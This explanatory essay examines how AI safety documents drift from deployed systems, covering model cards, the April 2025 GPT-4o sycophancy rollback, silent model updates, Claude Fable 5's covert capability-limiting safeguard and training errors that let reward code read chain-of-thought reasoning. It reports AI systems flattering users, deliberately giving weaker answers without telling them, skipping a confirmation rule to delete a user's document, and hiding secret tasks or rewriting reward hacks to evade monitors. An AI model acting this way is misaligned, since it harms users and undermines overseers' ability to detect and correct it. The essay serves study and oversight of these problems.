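# Keeping AI safety specifications in step with the systems they describe

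## How a safety document and a running system come apart

Companies that build AI systems publish documents about how those systems behave, how staff tested them and what protects people from them. A *safety specification* is any document that states what a system must or must not do, or which controls protect it. A *control* is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, a confirmation step before a payment, or a rule that engineers follow during training. Customers, regulators and outside researchers can rarely inspect the system, so they rely on the document. The document is reliable only while it matches the system, and the system changes far more often than the document does.

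### Who writes these documents, and for whom

Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a record of one or two pages. Commercial face recognition worked worse on darker-skinned women, and this had come to light only after release. Their template had nine sections, including intended use, test data and results for different groups of people. They intended it for many readers, from developers choosing a model to people affected by its decisions. The template also had a field for the model's version and how it differed from earlier ones, so they already expected models to change.

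Model cards became common, but many are short and contain little about safety. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of about 238 words. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang read 100 of the site's cards for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). More than 90% covered the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

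A *system card* describes the whole deployed product around a model, including its filters, and reports the tests that outsiders ran. Large developers write one for a major launch, and auditors, policymakers and business customers read it. A *safety framework*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published policy on which safeguards must be in place at each level of capability. It binds the company's staff, and governments can hold the company to it.

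A *behaviour specification*, or model spec, sets out how a model should handle ordinary and difficult requests. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is mainly for people, including the company's own employees, users and policymakers, and calls it "an interface, not an implementation".

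The smallest unit of a safety specification is the *guardrail*, a single rule that limits what an AI agent may do. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails in agent skills, which are packages of plain-language instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. The skill's developer writes the rule, for example that the agent must ask before deleting anything. The user may read it before installing the skill, and the agent reads it while working.

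What counts as a mismatch depends on the kind of claim a document makes. A card reports facts as of some date, a framework sets out commitments, and the Model Spec is partly a target, because OpenAI aims to write it zero to three months ahead of what its models do. A card that no longer matches the system is wrong, but a model that falls short of the Spec may only be behind schedule. An outsider would need test results to tell whether the model is late or has failed.

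### Four mismatches

A *stale control* is one whose description was once true but no longer matches the system. Suppose a system card accurately describes a filter that screens every answer, and six months later engineers add a faster route to the model that skips the filter.

An *unimplemented control* is one that the document describes but the system lacks. Li and colleagues found one in a skill for managing documents in Coda, an online editor. According to the skill's instructions, publishing a document required running a particular command with a confirmation flag. The agent tried that command, but the bundled program didn't have it. The agent then sent a request directly to Coda's web service and published the document without confirmation.

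A *vacuous control* exists and appears to pass, but only because the condition that would exercise it never arises or nobody tests it. The same skill required explicit confirmation for deletions "in interactive mode". An agent working on its own judged that it was not in interactive mode, so the rule had nothing to apply to, and it deleted the user's document. (Chip designers have a formal test for this kind of emptiness.)

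The remaining mismatch is behaviour that no document mentions. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the version of xAI's risk framework dated 20 August 2025, a month after the incident, contained no measures against such changes.

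A careful reader of the document would find none of these. Li and colleagues asked a language model to judge the Coda guardrails, and it rated them well written and clear.

### Traceability, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Engineers in older safety-critical industries, such as certified avionics, look for these gaps using *traceability*, which means recording links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Following the links forwards, they may find a requirement with no code, or with code but no test. Following them backwards, they may find a part of the system that matches no requirement. According to the engineering guide *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability*, this means either that someone forgot to write the requirement down or that the developers added something outside the project's scope.

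With a language model the middle link is looser, because much of the behaviour comes from training and no single function in the code produces it. The links can still be written out, and the table does this for three requirements from the April 11 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI published no such table, so the other two columns are reconstructed from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of how it trained and reviewed models that spring.

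| Requirement | Implementation | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranking instructions override lower-ranking ones | Training rewards for answers in line with the Spec | Evaluations of the instruction hierarchy |
| No prohibited content | Training rewards for safe answers | Evaluations of disallowed content |
| No flattery | A main reward signal that kept flattery in check | None |

OpenAI had a clear rule against flattery. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", it had written that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On Thursday, April 24, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system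 prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), attributed the sycophancy to training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The second, longer post-mortem (May 2) added that the release review had also failed.

The training fault came from several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes reward agreement, so the clicks probably made the model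 even more sycophantic.

OpenAI had several chances to catch this during its review. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it had not yet made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the release process. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the new version.

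The rule against flattery was therefore a vacuous control at release, because the review that the update passed never tested it. OpenAI had already begun, with an earlier edition of the Spec, to gather prompts for testing every principle. It is less clear that a sycophancy test would have stopped the launch. By its own account, the company then used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress than to block releases, and it could easily have treated a sycophancy score the same way. Linking a requirement to a test protects people only if a bad result can delay the launch. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same lesson, since it promised both to add the missing evaluation and to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

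There was no warning in the public documents either. OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", and it considered this a fairly subtle update. It didn't proactively announce the update, and later admitted that its release notes contained too little about the changes. Anyone who compared ChatGPT with the published Spec that weekend would have found that they contradicted each other, with no record of what had changed.

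Nearly all the internal details of this case come from OpenAI, which had reason to present it as an honest oversight. But its account is specific and unflattering, and OpenAI seems unlikely to have made up the detail about the missing test.

OpenAI has since published tests for much of its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts tied to 225 clauses, covering every policy section of the Spec. A model answers each prompt, and a second model grades the answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The answer complies if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, which predates parts of the Spec used to grade it. The suite also averages fewer than three prompts per clause, mostly everyday requests, so it can show a link between a clause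 and a model's behavior but not that the link is strong.

The problem affects more than one company. *SpecEval* (2025) covers 16 models from six developers, using each developer's own model to judge whether its models follow its published rules, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Chan's more basic complaint is that, for many specified behaviours, a reader cannot tell whether any evaluation exists. He cites the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, which addresses data-destroying actions but does not clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

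### Why the text falls behind

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible-AI principles into practice. They call it "code–document drift" when governance documents no longer accurately describe the deployed system. The cause they put first is that people write the documents by hand after development, and the data, the code, and the model's configuration and environment then change. The review is more useful for identifying causes of drift than for estimating how common it is, because many of its studies propose designs or prototypes, few follow a system in production for long, and the reviewers often disagreed at first about which papers to include.

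A second cause is that many teams change the system but no one team is responsible for its description. Mamirov and colleagues describe engineers who work on performance, safety staff who assess risk and communications staff who handle what the public reads, each keeping separate records. Nirujan and colleagues add that these groups differ in technical knowledge, so it is often unclear who should define a safeguard, who should build it and who should keep its description current. In a small example of this problem, OpenAI tested the components of its GPT-4o update separately and found them good, but trouble appeared when it combined them.

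Developers also have commercial reasons not to keep their documents current. Good documentation takes staff time away from the next release, and a detailed account of training can help competitors. Disclosure is largely voluntary. Mamirov and colleagues write that major changes to a model rarely lead to corresponding changes in its documents. This is consistent with those incentives, but their scoring measured how complete the documents were and did not track them over time.

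Errors in a safety document are harder to notice than errors in code. Wrong code often crashes a program or fails a test, which alerts somebody. A wrong sentence in a system card doesn't affect how the product runs, so the error remains until a reader who knows both the text and the system well notices it.

Software teams have long had an easy way to reduce mismatches between documentation and code, which is to update both in the same change. Chromium's *Documentation Best Practices* tells contributors to the open-source browser to do this so that a reviewer sees both together. Nirujan and colleagues describe DocML, a research tool that similarly links a model's documentation to its code and prompts developers to fill in the documentation while they work.

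AI agents that write code do not reliably update the documentation when they change the code. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 code changes that five agents submitted to open-source projects between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code but no documentation file. This is a rough measure of drift, because some changes need no new documentation and the count misses comments inside the code. The paper also has no human baseline for comparison, and today's agents may do better than those of 2025.

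The researchers' more worrying result is that when an agent had changed a file without documentation, a later change to that file came with documentation within 90 days in only 24% of cases, compared with 48% for files that an agent had documented the first time. Part of that gap exists because some projects care about documentation and others don't, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared files within the same project.

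## Whether the model that was tested is the model being served

People who rely on a system card months after its release assume that the company still runs the system it tested. Often their only evidence is that the model's name hasn't changed. That is weak evidence, because a company can replace almost every part of a system without renaming it.

### What can change behind a name

The innermost layer is the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that turn a prompt into an answer. A company can change them with more training or by *quantization*, which stores them at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. The conversation usually begins with a system prompt. *Classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and a router selects the model that handles each request. The outermost layer is the product surface, the app or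 programming interface (API) through which people reach the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 illustrates how much the outer layers matter, because the two products have identical weights. Mythos 5 is for a small group of vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for everyone and has classifiers that catch requests about subjects such as cybersecurity. Those requests then usually go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with about a fifth of Fable's attempts falling back to Opus 4.8 partway through. When the classifiers catch a request, Anthropic's apps show the user a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, while the API returns a refusal by default.

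A safety fix may exist only in the system prompt. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones, and it largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website. Companies that use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so their users wouldn't automatically get that fix.

### The alias "deepseek-chat"

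A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, and an *alias* is a name that may point to different snapshots over time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its main chat model under the alias "deepseek-chat", and DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten upgrades to the model behind that name between May 2024 and December 2025. Some upgrades were large, such as the one in March 2025 that raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. That September, DeepSeek replaced the model on the 22nd and again on the 29th. In April 2026 it pointed the alias at its next-generation model, V4-Flash, and said it would retire the name in July.

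Aliases are attractive because developers don't have to edit their code when the model changes, as with "deepseek-chat". But a 2024 safety test of "deepseek-chat" is weak evidence about the model served under that name a year later. Later names look more specific, but the models behind them also changed. DeepSeek put a retrained model behind "deepseek-v4-flash" in July 2026 and began routing requests for that name to V4.1 Flash in September.

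DeepSeek published all of these changes with dates, but the ten entries mostly describe gains in areas such as mathematics, coding and writing, and none mentions a safety test. A changelog helps only the people who read it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how fairness audits expire, records that Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to version 3.8 on October 8, 2026. It also found changes that providers disclosed in changelogs or on deprecation pages but not in the model's responses, where a customer's software might have detected them.

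The usual remedy is to "pin" a snapshot by calling it under its exact name, as Anthropic advised for production use in *The next generation of Claude Models*, its 2025 documentation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that, from the Claude 4.6 generation on, every model ID refers to a single snapshot whose weights never change. Pinning therefore keeps the weights constant, but not the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (which picks each next word), all of which can change under the same ID, according to the same page. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model starts behaving differently, an update to these parts is the most likely cause.

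### What outsiders can verify

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses *silent update* to mean a change in a deployed system's behaviour that its provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. DeepSeek's upgrades were not silent by that definition. Changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, are a better example. According to the blog post *Silent Quantization* (tianpan.co, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that three changes had made the tool's output worse for weeks before it traced and reversed them. Anthropic had not advertised any of them as a change of model.

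Single failures are harder to interpret. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed every test, and the one it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but language models choose their words partly at random, so one failure could easily be chance.

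Abraham and Bucknall studied whether an outsider could find out about such changes. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, which run models from several developers. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, notice before a model is retired and the links between safety tests and versions, plus four for hosts alone. One rater answered them from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and kept a quotation or API response as evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When all the companies scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for a counterexample.

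The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. Cohere scored 22 but had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The totals are less useful than the individual answers, because a company can earn three points on a numeric question, such as how many days' notice it gives before retiring a model, but only one for a verifiable link between a served model and its safety tests.

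| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider tie a served model to its evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

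Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but the changelogs record launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. Only three or four companies (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how an existing version behaves, and two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running.

The hosts also introduce differences. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs each model.

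Most of these companies test seriously and publish a good deal about it, but the connection between the tests and the product is the weak point. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Its API offers snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't say which snapshot produced which result. Anthropic came closest to making the connection clear. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

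The score of zero for tying a served model to its evaluation depends partly on a strict standard. The scoring guide's criterion is whether public information can connect an API model to a published evaluation. A customer who calls Opus 4.7 by its fixed ID and then reads its card has arguably done that. Abraham and Bucknall give no credit because only the company vouches for the name in the API's reply. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match the ones tested. This seems the right standard for an auditor, but a company could fail it without having changed anything.

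The study has other limits. It used only one rater, so there is no measure of how often a second would have disagreed. Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. The scorecard covers only disclosure and does not estimate how often silent updates happen. Abraham and Bucknall note that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

Independent testing could make up for some of this missing disclosure, but the terms of service of six of the nine companies may restrict it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking outright. The other five companies' terms prohibit building competing products, and those clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this doesn't show that a university group would lose access too.

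*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the same answer for 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met the paper's full criterion for linking a published evaluation to the served system. The two audits share their central terms and rely on the same kind of public documents, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

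The ICML paper adds four small probes of live systems:

- answers that steer a user away from a dangerous subject without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss
- DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests
- different languages within one deployment
- repeated probing over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness

Behaviour varied with the type of response, where the model was served, the language and the date. The researchers could not tell what caused the variation, because no public record links the system being served to the one that was evaluated, and new weights and a new filter can look the same from outside.

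Outsiders can at least detect that something has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output (a word or part of one) along with the probabilities the model assigned to the candidates. Those probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over time. It is cheap enough to run continuously. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each endpoint's behaviour with an earlier baseline and posts the changes on a public website. Neither method can show whether a change made the system less safe.

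### Three triggers for disclosure or new tests

Laws and codes of practice increasingly call for developers to update their documents after a "material" or "substantial" change, but usually don't define what counts as one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

A *capability trigger* applies when benchmark scores move past a set threshold, when refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or when a dangerous capability first appears. The company would then have to fully re-evaluate the model. A *drift trigger* applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, and the company would then have to update its documents. A *component trigger* applies whenever the company changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the router or the model's access to tools. The company would have to log the change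 publicly by a deadline, even if nobody had measured a difference in behaviour.

The drift trigger needs a measure of drift. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a simple one, which engineers would estimate on a fixed set of test requests:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests, $a_i$ is the type of outcome request $i$ gets from the old version of the system, such as an answer, an abstention or a handover to a person, and $b_i$ is the type it gets from the new version. Each request counts as 1 if the two types differ and 0 if they match, so $D$ is the share of requests whose outcome type changed. If 30 of 1,000 requests change from an answer to a refusal or the reverse, $D$ is 0.03, and engineers know which 30 to inspect. Some of those changes may be improvements.

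The measure misses changes in what an answer says if the type of outcome stays the same. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 would probably have scored close to zero, because it still answered the same requests, only worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest richer signals, such as shifts in a numerical summary of the answers' meaning, and one of these might have detected the change.

The GPT-4o update shows another gap, because the component trigger lists system prompts, classifiers, retrieval systems, routing, tools, computing budgets and tokenizers (which split text into units), but not weights. OpenAI had retrained the model, so the update would have created an obligation only if it had crossed a capability or drift threshold, and those thresholds don't exist yet. Adding weights to the list would easily close the gap.

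Abraham and Bucknall also warn that companies could tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifts, a risk that rotating the prompts or keeping them secret would reduce but not eliminate. The component trigger avoids that problem and doesn't require anyone to judge how important a change is, so it looks like the most practical of the three. It would be harder to enforce because outsiders can't see the components. Somebody would have to compare the public log with internal records, much as auditors of certified avionics check configuration records.

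### Claude Fable 5 and its changelog

Anthropic did better than most with Claude Fable 5, disclosing an unusual safeguard in the card it published at launch on June 9, 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the disclosure at length. When someone asked for help developing frontier language models, Fable would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

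Researchers were furious about the safeguard, which they could object to only because the card had described it accurately. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a former White House adviser called the policy "secret sabotage". By June 10 Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, so that flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8.

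The next day Anthropic issued a revised card with a changelog on its second page. The changelog lists the sections where the description of the safeguard changed, a footnote that Anthropic removed, and even the deletion of the word "further". A reader can see that a control changed, roughly when, and which passages it affected. Users of GPT-4o had no comparable record in April 2025.

But the changelog doesn't reproduce the old wording, so anyone who wants it needs an early copy or a blog like Willison's. The new text may also have been slightly premature, since Anthropic was still rolling out the visible version that week. The June 25 edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds more corrections. One changes the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. In another, Anthropic acknowledges that the card described a change in how it graded one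 benchmark, but that the published scores came from runs without that change.

Fable's safeguards kept changing. Anthropic suspended the model on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Another update on August 7 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

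Anthropic announced both updates in dated posts, but the model was still called Fable 5. The launch card's 84.3% on Terminal-Bench was measured with the June classifiers, so if more coding requests now fall back to Opus 4.8, that figure probably no longer describes the product. Anthropic's documentation says that infrastructure updates occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour, but an 85% drop in fallbacks is more than minor for people asking about their lab results. Anthropic gave the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, a new name and its own card on September 1.

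To work out what Fable 5 was on a given day that summer, a reader has to combine the card, its changelog and several blog posts. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping this information in a single system card, where the developer would post updates throughout the system's life and list each safety hazard it has fixed, with an identifier.

### Why companies hold details back

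*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the original Fable safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, with few false positives, and ready sooner.

This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees every refusal can keep rewording a request until one gets through. But a commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* replied that China would need only a few hours to learn to recognise the weakened answers, in which case the people fooled would mostly be ordinary users. Anthropic's practice also weakens the argument, because its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity were visible from the first day. The argument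 is also about hiding how a filter works or when it acts, and gives little reason to hide that a new version of the filter replaced an old one on a certain date.

Another likely objection, which Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to raise, is that triggers would increase compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes. The engineering looks manageable. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a guardrail system in which no version changes after release and several run side by side, so its operator should be able to tell which one handled a request. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files. Customers still have to trust Replicate to report the hash honestly, but they can at least hold it to a specific claim.

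Companies have a good reason not to let customers choose an old safety filter. If customers could still select Fable's June classifier, the bypass that Amazon found would still work. But a company can control which version runs and still publish the version number.

A company might also argue that most updates are too small to announce. OpenAI made that judgement about the GPT-4o update and was wrong.

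The objection about audits is probably the most candid. A public record of versions would help customers show that a product had got worse or that its safety card was out of date. Current contracts promise customers very little. *Auditing a Moving Target* notes that Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability, and that Together AI guarantees no stability unless a customer has a separate order form.

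## A training rule that the training code broke at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can rarely check what a company says about its model, but the company's engineers can read the code. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their training code had broken a rule they had set for themselves, and that they had released several models before anyone noticed.

### Why developers keep rewards away from the reasoning

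The rule concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of a second model called a monitor, to catch misbehaviour that might not show in the answer. In one experiment, OpenAI gave an agent a partly written program and told it to make all the automatic tests pass. A monitor that saw the agent's reasoning and actions was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

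Reinforcement learning could make this monitoring unreliable. Suppose the reward code, which scores each attempt at a task, also reads the reasoning and lowers the score when the model writes that it will fake a test result. The model can then score better by not faking results, or by faking them without writing that it will. Both may earn the same reward, so the developer could end up with a model that still cheats and a monitor that no longer detects it. To avoid this, developers try to score only the model's actions and final answer.

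An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much a monitor's feedback can help a model evade it. Anthropic took records of *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended, which its training monitor reliably caught. It asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. When the model had a single attempt, none of the hacks fell below the monitor's threshold for reporting a severe issue. When it had up to ten rounds of attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hostile because it doesn't train its models against that monitor.

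*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the readable reasoning of current models in its subtitle as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the public that they followed the rule. On December 5, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's statement, in a post that its co-founder Greg Brockman (2026) shared, was "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL" (reinforcement learning).

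### Anthropic's 8%

Anthropic made the first disclosure in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April 7 report on Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. A technical error in some *environments*, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, had let reward code see the chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The faulty environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no separate figures for them.

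Natural 20's newsletter article *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* noted the same admission in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card. Anthropic put the share for that model at 7.8%.

The error may have been harmless in many of these episodes. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will ignore any reasoning it receives. But Anthropic says the reasoning also reached preference models in some cases. These AI graders judge how good a response is, and one could easily mark down a model that admits to cutting corners. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

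Some of its test results fit that possibility. In SHADE-Arena, an agent gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and has to complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected in about 3.8% of its runs with long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In February Anthropic had suggested other reasons why Opus 4.6 mentioned the task less often, including early training on reasoning that older models wrote. The grading error is another possible cause, and these results can't distinguish between the explanations.

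Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview hides information in the wording of its reasoning. When Anthropic replaced the reasoning with a paraphrase, the model did just as well on mathematics problems. This is good evidence against a secret code, at least in mathematics. The test gives much weaker evidence about whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning, which grading the reasoning would encourage.

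### What the Opus 4.6 card had said

Anthropic had already reported a tiny leak of this kind in its February system card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it had tried to avoid directly influencing the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but a technical error had factored the reasoning into the reward signal in under 0.01% of episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

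This seems to have been a separate error, and the figure may well be accurate for it. But a reader of the card would have concluded that the rule had held in more than 99.99% of Opus 4.6's episodes. If the larger error affected Opus 4.6 about as much as it affected Mythos Preview, the true share of episodes in which the code broke the rule was at least 800 times what the card indicated. In those episodes the rule was an unimplemented control, because Anthropic had described it but the reward code didn't follow it.

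Anthropic has corrected even small errors in this card. By March 6 it had lowered one benchmark score from 53.1% to 53.0% and another from 83.97% to 83.73%, with a dated changelog entry for each. Those entries predate the April disclosure, and none of them concerns the passage on reasoning. It is unclear whether a later edition corrects that passage. Correcting it would be more useful than correcting the scores, because the April disclosure is in a report about a different model, which someone deciding whether to trust Opus 4.6's reasoning has little reason to open.

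### Redwood's criticism

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, responded with a post titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The post lists the two errors above and one other incident, in which Claude Opus 4 was trained with its reasoning exposed to oversight, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear internally about whether it wanted to avoid this.

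Redwood argues that after the small error Anthropic should have changed its process so that at least this fault could not recur. The dates strengthen the criticism because both errors occurred in the training of Opus 4.6. The large error was already there to find when Anthropic investigated the small one, but Anthropic did not report it until April.

Redwood is more concerned about future models. Companies plan to rely on safety evaluations to detect when a model has become dangerous, and an evaluation is only informative if training hasn't shaped the model to pass it. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as companies hand more of the development work to AI systems, which currently optimize mostly for whatever someone might check. Distorted reasoning can also spread from one model to the next, because developers use older models' reasoning to start training new ones.

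Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on readable reasoning, and doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. Anthropic writes that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. This makes the error less dangerous, but the system card was still inaccurate. In the April report, Anthropic conceded that mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security showed a standard of rigour that would not be enough for more capable models.

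In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood suggests the rule was broken because many groups probably build training environments in parallel, any of them can expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody is responsible for checking them all. Anthropic did review environments before training, looking for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It separately searched for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. It mentions no check for exposed reasoning, so this rule, like OpenAI's rule against flattery in 2025, seems to have had no test.

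### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. Its evidence was that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, as the older model o3 had in published excerpts, and that some OpenAI staff were reportedly working hard on the problem. On April 23, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called readable reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

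Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. According to a summary in *AI News*, OpenAI published the finding on May 7, and the affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. Some graders, the AI models that score each attempt, had been able to read the reasoning. These graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes.

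Redwood's praise was reasonable given what it knew. The models named in the disclosure are all newer than o3, and a model that had a little of its reasoning graded in training might still admit to plenty of misbehaviour. OpenAI itself learned of the problem only after it built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs.

OpenAI then looked for damage and found no clear sign of it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence, which OpenAI had shared with Redwood in draft:

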